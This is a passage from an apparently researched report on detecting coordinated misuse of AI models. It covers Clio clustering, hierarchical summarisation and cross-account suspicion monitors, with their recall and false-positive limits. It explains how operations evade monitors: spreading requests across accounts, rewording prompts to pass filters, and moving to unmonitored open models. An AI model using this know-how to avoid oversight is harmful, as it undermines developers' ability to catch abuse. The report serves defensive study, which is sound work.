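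The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The study can't provide a detection rate. Recall, the share of real cases that a detector catches, is

recall = cases caught / (cases caught + cases missed)

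Anthropic had caught all 832 accounts in the study. If another 168 malicious accounts escaped, recall would be 832 out of 1,000, or about 83%. If 99,168 escaped, it would be under 1%. The 832 accounts would look the same either way, so they can't be used to estimate recall. The total number caught is also unknown, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They also couldn't work out how often Anthropic's detectors flag innocent people, because they had no sample of harmless accounts.

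Choosing the most detailed accounts is a particular problem for cross-account detection because it probably underrepresents people who, like the ScopeCreep developer, make one small request per account and leave little detail in any of them. The researchers also use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably and do not report how many accounts shared a controller. If the Bangladeshi operator had been a hacker, they might have counted that operator's 29 accounts as 29 people.

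### Reach, and what happens after a ban

Most of the influence operations reached few people. Anthropic placed none of the nine operations it rated above Category 4, and the Central African operation reached Category 4 because it had a real radio station. In one Category 2 case, OpenAI found that the only replies to a post often came from other accounts run by the same operators. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the fake think tank, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, had low view counts and reached the lower end of Category 3.

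Reach seems to depend more on who posts a text than on who wrote it. Of the six Rybar posts that OpenAI found on X, the most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. All six posts came from the same prompt, but their wording varied, so this was not a controlled test.

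The Russian operation from October 2026 was much more successful. CNA reports that it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, and that it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Its think tank employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. OpenAI therefore saw mostly those reports, while the operation's main activities took place outside ChatGPT.

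A low rating is also poor evidence that a ban worked. Anthropic believes it stopped the fake-news network before it could build a real audience. But the network's articles had drawn little response before the ban, and people might have kept ignoring them without it.

Some operations also survive being caught. OpenAI (2025) described renewed activity by an operation it had first reported in October 2024, although its main X account had only 172 followers by August 2025. Operators can switch to a model that nobody monitors. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled what propagandists pay to produce content and concluded that monitoring a commercial model does little to raise their costs if they can use an open-source one instead.

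Musser's figures predate current models, but the Chinese law enforcement case fits his conclusion. According to the user's reports, colleagues had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, which they could run on their own computers. Once operators do that, the developer that banned them can no longer see their work, so a fall in detected misuse could mean either that misuse has declined or that it has moved elsewhere.

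### From finding cases to counting councils

One well-documented case is enough to prove that investigators can link accounts, and the Bangladeshi operation and ScopeCreep are both good examples. Linking can be useful even if it usually fails, because a developer that finds only one network in ten can still ban that network and warn its targets.

In five of Anthropic's nine cases, though, users revealed what they were hiding. Investigators would not have that advantage with the 400 hypothetical councils, because a planning officer is hiding nothing and might never mention in any session whether anyone still checks the drafts.

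The missing detection rate also matters more for delegation, because the harm depends on the total. Suppose a developer searches for councils that delegate planning decisions to the assistant and finds 40 out of 500. If the search caught them all, the other 460 still make their own decisions and have planning officers to lend. If it caught one in ten, 400 have delegated, and councils may no longer be able to borrow officers from each other. The developer can't tell from the published cases which is true.

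## Finding patterns by grouping conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built in 2024 that sorts a large sample of conversations by what people asked for, so that staff can look through the groups for anything odd. Staff don't need a suspect or a prior definition of misuse, whereas an investigation that starts from a suspicious account can only extend a case someone has already noticed. The method can also group activity that breaks no rule, which makes it a more promising way to look for delegation than payment cards or memory files.

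### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", first extracts facets from each conversation. A facet is a feature such as the language, the number of turns or the user's request. A simple program can count the turns, while a small Claude model reads the conversation and summarizes the request in at most two sentences, leaving out names.

Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "help writing a cover letter" ends up near "advice on a job application" even though the wording differs.

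Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, where k is the number of clusters and the analyst chooses it. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, reassigns them all, and continues until little changes. The aim is to make this total small:

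total = sum, over all conversations, of (distance from the embedding to its cluster's centre)²

Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits badly. Tamkin and colleagues found that types of conversation blend into one another, so the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary.

A larger Claude model names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, which helps it identify what distinguishes the cluster. Claude then arranges the clusters, which may number in the thousands, in a hierarchy by proposing broader headings and assigning each cluster to the one that fits best. In one conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asked for a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the conversation in a cluster on social media captions, under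 a heading on social media content, which came under digital marketing. Analysts can browse the hierarchy or view the clusters on a map, coloured by size or growth.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a developer can afford to do this often.

Whether a hidden network shows up depends partly on what Clio summarises. If it summarises the topic, it groups people who write about the same thing. Summarising the prompting style instead groups accounts that use the same odd template, even if they write about different things.

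Detection also depends on how many conversations a network produces. The cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, a network with 300 conversations in the sample could fill several clusters, while one with ten would probably be missed among ordinary requests on the same subject. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because operators could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

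### How well the sorting works

Anthropic's staff checked each step by hand on real conversations, then tested the whole process on synthetic ones.

| What they checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries match the conversations | 200 conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
| Conversations belong in their clusters | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | 97% |
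| Broader headings fit their contents | 1,094 assignments | 97% |
| Whole process, ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations | 94% |
| Whole process, harmful topics | 19,488 synthetic conversations | 84% |

For the synthetic tests, Claude wrote conversations in 15 languages from a list of topics. Clio summarised and clustered them without seeing the list. The researchers then supplied the list as a set of headings and measured how often conversations were placed under the right one. Random guessing would have scored 5% on the ordinary topics. The score was lower on harmful topics, which Tamkin and colleagues attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlap between the topics.

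These are good results for sorting by topic, though conversations written to match a list are probably easier to sort than real ones. The summaries failed mostly on long conversations about several things, where the model left out some requests.

Tamkin and colleagues report no test of how well Clio finds coordinated accounts, so it has no published recall for networks. They could have measured this by planting networks of different sizes in ordinary traffic and counting how many stood out. They accept that Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent. It is also unsuited to detecting rare events, because a single catastrophic request does not form a cluster.

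### Three networks that stood out

The best-known discovery made with Clio is a spam operation. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for keywords on the same topic, to help web pages rank higher in search results. Any blogger might ask for these, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, dates the discovery to late September.

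Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that the operators worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past the company's usual filters. But on Clio's map, their requests formed a cluster away from the popular subjects. Anthropic's trust and safety team investigated the accounts, concluded that they were a network producing spam through the free version of Claude, and removed them. Comparing accounts uncovered an operation that nobody seems to have suspected, and Anthropic's nine influence cases from 2026 do not provide this kind of evidence.

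The other two finds are weaker examples of hidden misuse. In one, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits such content, so a reader would have seen a violation in a single conversation. But Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for a single violation of this kind, and it removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

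In the remaining case, several accounts with a large amount of suspicious traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues do not explain what made the traffic look suspicious, and simply counting each account's messages might have led to the same suspicion.

Several of the networks varied their text enough to escape software that searches for matching strings, but Clio still grouped their requests because the meaning was the same.

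In each case, people had to investigate the accounts before they could tell what the cluster meant. Marketing students doing the same exercise could also produce a cluster of keyword requests on one topic. To tell them from spammers, someone would have to look at who held the accounts and what else they did. Anthropic therefore takes no automatic action against accounts based on a cluster alone. It has not reported how many accounts these networks contained or how many suspicious clusters proved innocent, so outsiders can't calculate a false positive rate.

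Clusters also help check the filters that read one conversation at a time. Anthropic had Claude rate how worrying a sample of conversations was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share its filters had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Staff could find the filters' mistakes by looking at the clusters where they disagreed. The filters often missed sexual content when a user asked for a translation of it, and they wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. A reviewer who saw one wrongly flagged CV might take it for a random error, but a cluster of them shows that the filter makes the same mistake repeatedly.

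### One version for research, another for enforcement

Anthropic uses one version of Clio to study how people use Claude and another to catch misuse. Anthropic tells customers in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees cannot access raw conversations through the research version, but authorised staff can link the safety version's results to individual accounts.

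The research version protects privacy at several points. Claude leaves private details out of both the conversation summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, though Anthropic has not published the minimums. Finally, Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could identify a person or a small group. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to cover a business with 15 staff.

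Clio's developers tested its privacy protections on 5,000 conversations, using a Claude model to rate the privacy of the text at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The rating model had scored 98% on a separate test with known answers. The results are encouraging, but they come from a sample, and Clio does not offer the kind of mathematical guarantee that some statistical agencies use.

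The safety version drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. It has to, because investigators want to find operations run from as few as four accounts, which the research version would discard.

The versions also cover different customers. The results published in 2024 came only from people using Claude's free and Pro plans, which left out business customers, including everyone whose own software calls Claude through the API. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on some of the API traffic. Both kinds of analysis exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain. Anthropic has since published aggregate data on API use, but large organisations, which make decisions about other people, remain harder to study than individuals.

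### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. This created a monitoring problem, because a request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. A filter that scores each click separately would find nothing wrong in either case.

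Four months later, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a way of looking at the clicks together. Claude first summarises each interaction, recording what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), but its summary takes a few hundred, so hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt. Claude then uses them to write a report that describes the overall pattern of use, rates any harm and cites the interactions that illustrate it.

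If the report looks worrying, a staff member reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The sample is useful because the model picks its citations to support a conclusion it has already reached.

Anthropic's reviewers judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. A click farm would become visible only in the second-level reports. Sumers and colleagues compared those reports with human judgement and call them highly reliable, but they published no figures.

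The method did catch attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm its designers had not listed. Their instructions described the harms to look for but also told Claude to flag anything else plainly harmful. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst misuse Sumers and colleagues had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Hierarchical summarisation usually covers one user at a time, so it would suit a case like the UAE operator, who kept five lines of work in a single account. It would do little against the ScopeCreep developer, who used each account for only one conversation and so left no longer history to summarise. Clio compares many users but reduces each conversation to a sentence or two. Staff could combine the methods by using a Clio cluster to identify a group of accounts and then summarising the history of each.

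Anthropic soon used both techniques more widely. Vaudano, a blogger, notes that Anthropic's April 2025 misuse report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, names them both. Sumers and colleagues planned to extend their technique to hacking and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, which summarises the company's monitoring, adds influence operations to the list.

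### Asking how people behave

Anthropic later renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and in spring 2026 let outside researchers design studies with it. Anthropic (2026) reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and their sizes.

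Many of these questions went beyond the topic of a conversation. The Stanford group, for example, wanted to know what people hand over to Claude and who directs the work. Such questions come much closer to measuring delegation than a list of topics does, but they require Claude to judge behaviour, so there is less reason to trust the answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about topic. Nobody had validated questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state in the same way.

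In the appendix's hypothetical example of what can go wrong, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running. Claude has to answer for every conversation, so it might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if a question about harm requires a problem to be named in every conversation, Claude will find one, and the results will make problems look more common than they are.

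Cluster labels can exaggerate too. Anthropic instructs Claude to describe harmful behaviour specifically, and to slightly favour labels that do so. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may end up in a cluster about "uncredentialed legal advice". An investigator looking for misuse can tolerate this, because they go on to read the conversations and discard the false alarms. A researcher measuring how common something is doesn't have that check. The outside teams could not read the conversations, which made badly worded questions hard to catch.

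The teams practised on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. But WildChat's users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the results from one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common a behaviour is, even when the labels are fair. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. About one Claude conversation in ten covers several topics but gets only one description. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so one label may cover unrelated activities. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to count them, and using clusters to see what each category contains.

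Privacy protections may soon make small patterns harder to find. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters. The team failed, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy breach, but it still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. A practice that has spread to only a few dozen organisations might then never appear.

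### A cluster of planning decisions

If 400 hypothetical councils used the assistant for planning decisions, the volume would make the practice easy to see. At 2,000 decisions each and one session per decision, they would generate 800,000 sessions a year. If sampling included the councils, a sample of one session in a hundred would contain about 8,000 of these. A cluster with a name like "Assess planning applications and draft decisions" would probably appear, and analysts could watch it grow from year to year.

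They could also look for it deliberately. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and ran Clio on those alone. A developer could do the same for planning, and asking a yes-or-no question about whether each session was used to decide an application should give a better count than the size of a cluster. This would improve on the linking signals because the search doesn't need a suspect or a tip.

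However, the research version might never include the councils, because the 2026 studies left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, the accounts a council would be likely to use. The research version would also discard the cluster if all the sessions came through one supplier's account, even if they contained many thousands of decisions, whereas the safety version could keep it.

Even if councils used separate accounts, the developer could count decisions more easily than it could count councils. Claude removes proper nouns from the summaries, and Clio does not support analysis by geography, so a cluster of 8,000 sessions could come from 400 councils in one country or from a much smaller share of councils in each of twenty countries.

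More seriously, the label would not show whether officials still review the output. Officials read drafts outside the session, on a screen or on paper. If a researcher asked Claude whether anyone had checked each decision, it would have to guess, as it did with the attitude to running. If the researcher allowed "cannot tell" as an answer, it would be correct for most sessions. An official who argues with the assistant leaves some trace, because the session has more turns. But a colleague who corrects the draft afterwards in the council's own software leaves the same record as one who signs it unread.

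The cluster's name could overstate or understate how much oversight officials exercise. The supplier's standing instructions might describe every output as a draft for an official to consider, and Claude could repeat that in the name when no official was considering anything. Or Claude might name the cluster "Issue building permits without human oversight" although officials were reading every page.

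Councils could examine their own use more closely. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes Smart Reports, a feature for Anthropic's Enterprise customers. An administrator chooses a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude sorts a sample of the team's sessions by type of work and adds the cost. A council might learn from this that most of its planning work now goes through Claude, but it would learn nothing about the other 399 councils.

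When Clio found the spam network, staff could investigate the accounts to learn what the cluster meant. Anthropic authorises a few people to read conversations that it has flagged for violating its rules, but the councils' sessions violate none. Even reading the sessions would not show whether anyone still checks the drafts, so someone would have to ask the planning offices.

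## Experiments with monitors that compare accounts

Neither the published cases nor Clio has a recall figure, because nobody knows how many operations they missed. Researchers can measure recall by mixing a known number of harmful campaigns into harmless traffic, running a monitor over it and counting how many it catches. However, the attackers in these experiments are artificial, and often the traffic is too.

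### One user's history

The simpler experiments compare sessions within one account. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor built around a checklist. Experts list the components that each type of attack requires, such as a copy of a login page or code for sending email. A model records which components each session has produced, and the monitor keeps a running inventory for each user. Components stay in the inventory once they appear, so harmless sessions don't reduce the total, and repeated components count only once. The monitor flags a user when the inventory covers a set fraction of the list for one type of attack.

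In a test on 336 scenarios, a monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72.0%, and the checklist caught 75.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from looking across sessions, whichever method was used. The checklist can detect attacks whose pieces look entirely harmless, but only because someone has written down in advance what those pieces accomplish together.

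In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried a method that needs no list of components. They simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. Their monitor scored every request for suspicion, then gave each user's 30 highest-scoring requests to a language model to judge together. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). With the larger of two judging models, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller one, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on having a model that can interpret the requests together. False positives still rose when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

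All of these monitors need the pieces to be in one account, so they would miss someone like the ScopeCreep developer.

### Adding up weak suspicion

In May 2026, the same group published a test of a monitor that compares accounts. The monitor processes requests as they arrive, whereas Clio periodically sorts a sample of past conversations.

The monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then turns the request into an embedding and assigns it to the nearest cluster, regardless of which account sent it. Each cluster stores its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the strongest scores:

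cluster score = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Here s₁ to sₖ are the k highest suspicion scores in the cluster. If the total passes a threshold, a second language model reads the stored requests together and decides whether they form a harmful pattern. A single request can also trigger this review if it is suspicious enough.

Suppose the monitor adds up the five strongest scores and calls the second model when their total reaches 2.0, or when any one request scores 0.8. Five accounts send one request each, all about the same company's server, and the requests score 0.35, 0.45, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.40. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time and flags anything above 0.8 would let all five through. Here, the first four add up to 1.70 and the fifth brings the total to 2.10, so the second model reads all five and may recognise a break-in.

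The monitor adds up only the highest scores because the sum of all scores would mostly reflect the number of requests. A thousand harmless requests that score 0.02 each would total 20, ten times the threshold, but the top five would total only 0.10. Few requests lead to a review, so the monitor adds negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

### What the monitor caught

The group ran the monitor on simulated data-centre traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The harmful conversations came from AI agents that split hard cybersecurity tasks across many accounts, so that each conversation looked like ordinary technical work.

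In the results, recall counts whole campaigns, while the false positive rate counts single harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reads one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Compares accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Reads one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
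| 100 | Reads one conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, comparing accounts caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 at the same false positive rate. It reached 85% recall with fewer than half as many false positives. It also caught campaigns about 30% earlier, before they reached their most harmful stages.

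This is a moderate improvement. A monitor that read single conversations still caught more than half of these campaigns, even though the group designed them so that no single conversation would reveal them. As in many published cases, some of the evidence was visible without comparing accounts.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with access to its scores and clusters. One weakness they exposed was that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false positives, which the group addressed in the final design. The monitor also caught people trying to talk a model out of its rules, though its designers hadn't built it for that. These people tend to reuse versions of the same trick, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More activity within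 one conversation helped at first, then stopped making a difference.

### What the false positives would cost

A false positive rate of 1.47% may sound low, but developers handle a great many conversations:

1,000,000 harmless conversations × 0.0147 = 14,700 false flags

If a member of staff spent five minutes on each flag, checking them would take 1,225 hours.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the misuse is. The test had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones. At that ratio, there would be 10,000 harmful conversations for the million harmless ones, and about six flags in ten would be false even if the monitor flagged every harmful conversation. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, which may be more realistic for an ordinary service, at most 100 of about 14,800 flags would be correct.

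Developers have rejected much lower false positive rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes filters that Anthropic uses against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to deploy. The new one flags 0.05%. These filters read one conversation at a time, and their job is easier because making nerve gas has far less in common with everyday technical work than hacking does. The researchers who tested the cross-account monitor also gave its second model deliberately strict instructions, which warned that the policy could block legitimate security work. Still, the monitor's false positive rate was 29 times that of Anthropic's new filters.

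An AI company can respond to a flagged account without banning it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when automated systems mistake a developer's work for hacking, the company may send the requests to GPT-5.2 instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. Affected users can regain access to the newer model by joining a trusted-access programme. Rerouting requests inconveniences security firms, but it lets an AI company tolerate more mistakes than it could if each one closed an account.

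### A test on real conversations

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether a developer could use questions alone to detect a campaign to copy its model, once payment and network data had failed to link the accounts. Khilar used real chatbot conversations from WildChat as the harmless traffic and added 50 copying accounts, each about as busy as a typical user. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose combined questions stood out from those of previous weeks.

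After finalizing the monitor, Khilar ran it once on 17 weeks of conversations not used in its design. It caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, depending on the version, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught essentially none. This is good evidence that comparing accounts can reveal a pattern that no single account shows. Khilar also wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and reports that 74 of them failed, which makes the successes easier to believe.

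This monitor needs no suspicion score, which is useful because a maths question meant for copying a model looks like any other maths question. But it doesn't show why a group stands out. In the earlier tests, a harmless user who gave the model a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, roughly as often as a real copying campaign did. Khilar concludes that such a monitor can detect a campaign only when the campaign stands out more than every harmless group active that week.

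The planted accounts were also far more concentrated than real ones would be. They made up 14% to 50% of each sample, whereas 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without many false alarms.

The monitor did much better when it was given 30% of a campaign's accounts to start from. It could then identify 96 to 100% of the full set, though Khilar chose the thresholds knowing the answers and told the monitor how large the campaign was. Investigators work in a similar way, starting from one suspicious account and tracing the rest of the network.

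### Would 400 councils set off the monitor?

The cross-account monitor from May 2026 adds up suspicion, so it works only if each piece of an attack looks at least slightly suspicious by itself. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) argues that once the pieces look the same as harmless traffic, no monitor that examines them separately can detect them. The kitchen extension from the planning example might score 0.01. The 400 hypothetical councils would produce about 800,000 such sessions a year, but the five highest scores would still total only about 0.05. A threshold low enough to catch that would send nearly every cluster on the service for review. Adding up all the scores would give about 8,000, but this would amount to counting sessions.

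The monitor could score something other than suspicion, such as risky behaviour in the AI's responses. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* for psychological harm, which a developer can't observe directly because it may build up over many conversations and depends on the person. The developer can instead add up the signs of risky behaviour over time. On conversations that people had labelled, their best detector had an average precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.86 and an average recall of 0.76.

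For planning, the score could be 1 whenever the assistant recommends an outcome. An inventory like the one in Isak and Dressman's monitor could also record whether a council has used the assistant to assess applications, write the reasons, answer objections and prepare for appeals. A council that uses the assistant for every task on the list has handed over more of the job than one that only gets help with wording. But experts would first have to agree on the list, and it would show what the assistant did but not whether an official could still do it.

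Another condition is that the pieces resemble one another. In experiments, the cross-account monitor helped when an attack left enough related evidence to cluster. The councils easily meet this condition, because planning decisions written with the same assistant would cluster very well. Delegation across a wider range of decisions might not. A council could also hand over decisions about housing, school places and parking appeals, which would end up in different clusters, and the monitor never adds totals across clusters.

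Because attacks are rare, false positives are a bigger problem, as the calculation above shows, but a cluster full of suspicious requests is also unusual enough to deserve a closer look. The councils' sessions might be a tiny part of all traffic, but they would be the normal case among conversations that decide planning applications. Khilar's monitor might detect them if they all started in the same week. But it compares each week's traffic with that of the previous four weeks, partly so that slow changes don't trigger it. If 400 councils adopted the assistant over four years, about two would join each week, and each month's traffic would look much like the last.

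Finally, the pieces of an attack serve one goal. One session might find a password that another uses, so a model that reads both can work out what the attacker is trying to do. If the same model read five sessions about planning decisions, it would find five kitchen extensions in different towns, with no common plan to reconstruct. The decisions are connected because fewer people are learning to make them, and that happens outside the conversations.

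Khilar also sets out a mathematical limit that would apply even to a monitor designed for delegation. Suppose a harmless group sometimes sends exactly the same kind of requests as a harmful one. A monitor that sees only the requests must react to both groups equally often, so every gain in recall brings more false alarms:

chance of catching the harmful group ≤ false alarm rate ÷ chance that the harmless group is present

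If the developer accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks and the harmless group appears in half of all weeks, the monitor can catch the harmful group at most 2% of the time.

Councils whose officials read every draft may send the same requests as councils whose officials sign without reading. If the careful councils would produce that traffic every week, the probability on the right side of the formula is 1. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would then detect the careless councils in at most 1% of weeks, which is no better than raising alarms at random at the same rate.

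## Telling coordination from many people acting alike

Researchers who study social media have spent years trying to distinguish coordinated accounts from people who merely behave alike. Most of their work is on Twitter, now X, where outsiders can see what accounts post but not who pays for them or where they connect from, so researchers have to infer coordination from behaviour alone. They have tried their methods on known propagandists and on members of Congress, academics and pension campaigners.

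### From shared items to linked accounts

Much of this research follows a procedure that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. Researchers first choose a behaviour that might reveal coordination, such as sharing links or reposting messages. They connect each account to the items it shared, then use those connections to build a network of only accounts, where accounts with more similar items have stronger links. They then discard the weak links and look for groups among the accounts that remain.

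As with prompts, an obscure item that two accounts share is better evidence of a connection than a popular one. Researchers therefore usually give an item less weight the more accounts use it. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use this formula:

weight of an item = ln(1 + all accounts ÷ accounts that used the item)

Among 10,000 accounts, an item that 5,000 used has a weight of 1.1, and one that five used has a weight of 7.6. Each account then gets a list with one number per item, which is how often the account used the item multiplied by the item's weight. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if they share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

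Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five kinds of behaviour. In one test, which covered the period before the 2018 US midterm elections, they looked for accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group on 22 October had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever someone died from gun violence, the app tweeted at President Trump to call for stricter gun laws.

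The accounts were connected, since one app was posting for all of them. But an analyst could describe them either as a network with a common controller or as 404 people who supported a campaign and let its app post for them. The hashtags fit both descriptions. Pacheco and colleagues mention a similar problem with the share buttons on news websites, which make unconnected readers post identical messages.

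In other tests, they kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links. A cut-off like this always leaves some accounts linked, even if nobody is coordinating. The procedure assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so researchers need to know how similar independent users' behavior would be.

### How much overlap independence predicts

Suppose an AI developer compares two accounts, each of which has made 20 distinctive requests from a pool of 10,000 possible ones. If both chose at random, the average number of requests in common would be:

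20 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04

Nearly all such pairs would share nothing. The chance of sharing five or more is about three in ten billion, so a developer that compared two accounts and found five in common would have good reason to doubt that the two had chosen independently. But if it had compared every pair on a service with a million accounts, it should expect roughly 140 pairs to share that many by chance.

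Now suppose the accounts belong to two students at different universities who have never met. They have the same essay deadline, and 15 of the requests are ones that the essay calls for. If each student has a 60% chance of making each of those requests, the average overlap from these alone is:

15 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 5.4

This is 135 times what independence predicts. About two times in three, the students would share at least five of the requests.

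A statistical test would correctly reject independence for these two accounts, because the deadline influenced both. But that result wouldn't show that the students were in contact or that someone was directing them. A developer that knew about the deadline could include it in the calculation, and an overlap of five would then look ordinary, though an overlap of 12 would still be surprising. Developers can't adjust for a common cause they don't know about.

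### What researchers count as chance

A null model describes what accounts would do if they were not coordinating. Silva and colleagues in effect shuffle the items among the accounts, while preserving how active each account is and how popular each item is. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a similarity at least as high as the real one. A small p-value means that activity and popularity do not easily explain the similarity.

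The adjustment can change the result. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74, so a fixed similarity threshold would have treated them the same way. But the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, because accounts that post a lot share many popular hashtags even without coordination.

Silva and colleagues tested several versions of their method on nine known operations. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was nearly perfect for one Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 for an Iranian one, so it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's accounts. The null model also leaves out topics, communities and timing, so people with shared interests can still look coordinated.

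Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined how much the choice of null model matters. For 26 known operations, they built a separate network for each of seven kinds of action, such as reposting a message or using a hashtag. They then measured how quickly accounts followed one another in acting on the same item. They used four null models, which differ in the timing patterns they attribute to chance.

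| What the null model allows for | Networks in which the operation should be easy to detect |
|---|---|
| The overall period of activity | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Each account's usual hours on each day of the week | 54% |
| The rise and fall of interest in each item | 36% |

All four rows describe the same account activity. Once the model allowed for many people reacting to the same viral item, half of the networks had no measurable sign of coordination. Some of that drop comes from a flaw in the data, which include only a sample of ordinary accounts. Many items therefore had just two users, too few for the model to find anything unusual.

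Models that allow for more shared causes aren't always better at detecting coordination. The two simplest models made ordinary accounts look synchronised, but they were also the best at picking out the known operations. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that this may be because platforms catch the operations that make little effort to imitate normal timing.

They also calculated how similar a group must be before any test can reliably detect it. Each pair of accounts gets a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the pair's p-value, and independent pairs average 0. For a group of k accounts among n, the average score inside the group has to exceed roughly the smaller of these two numbers:

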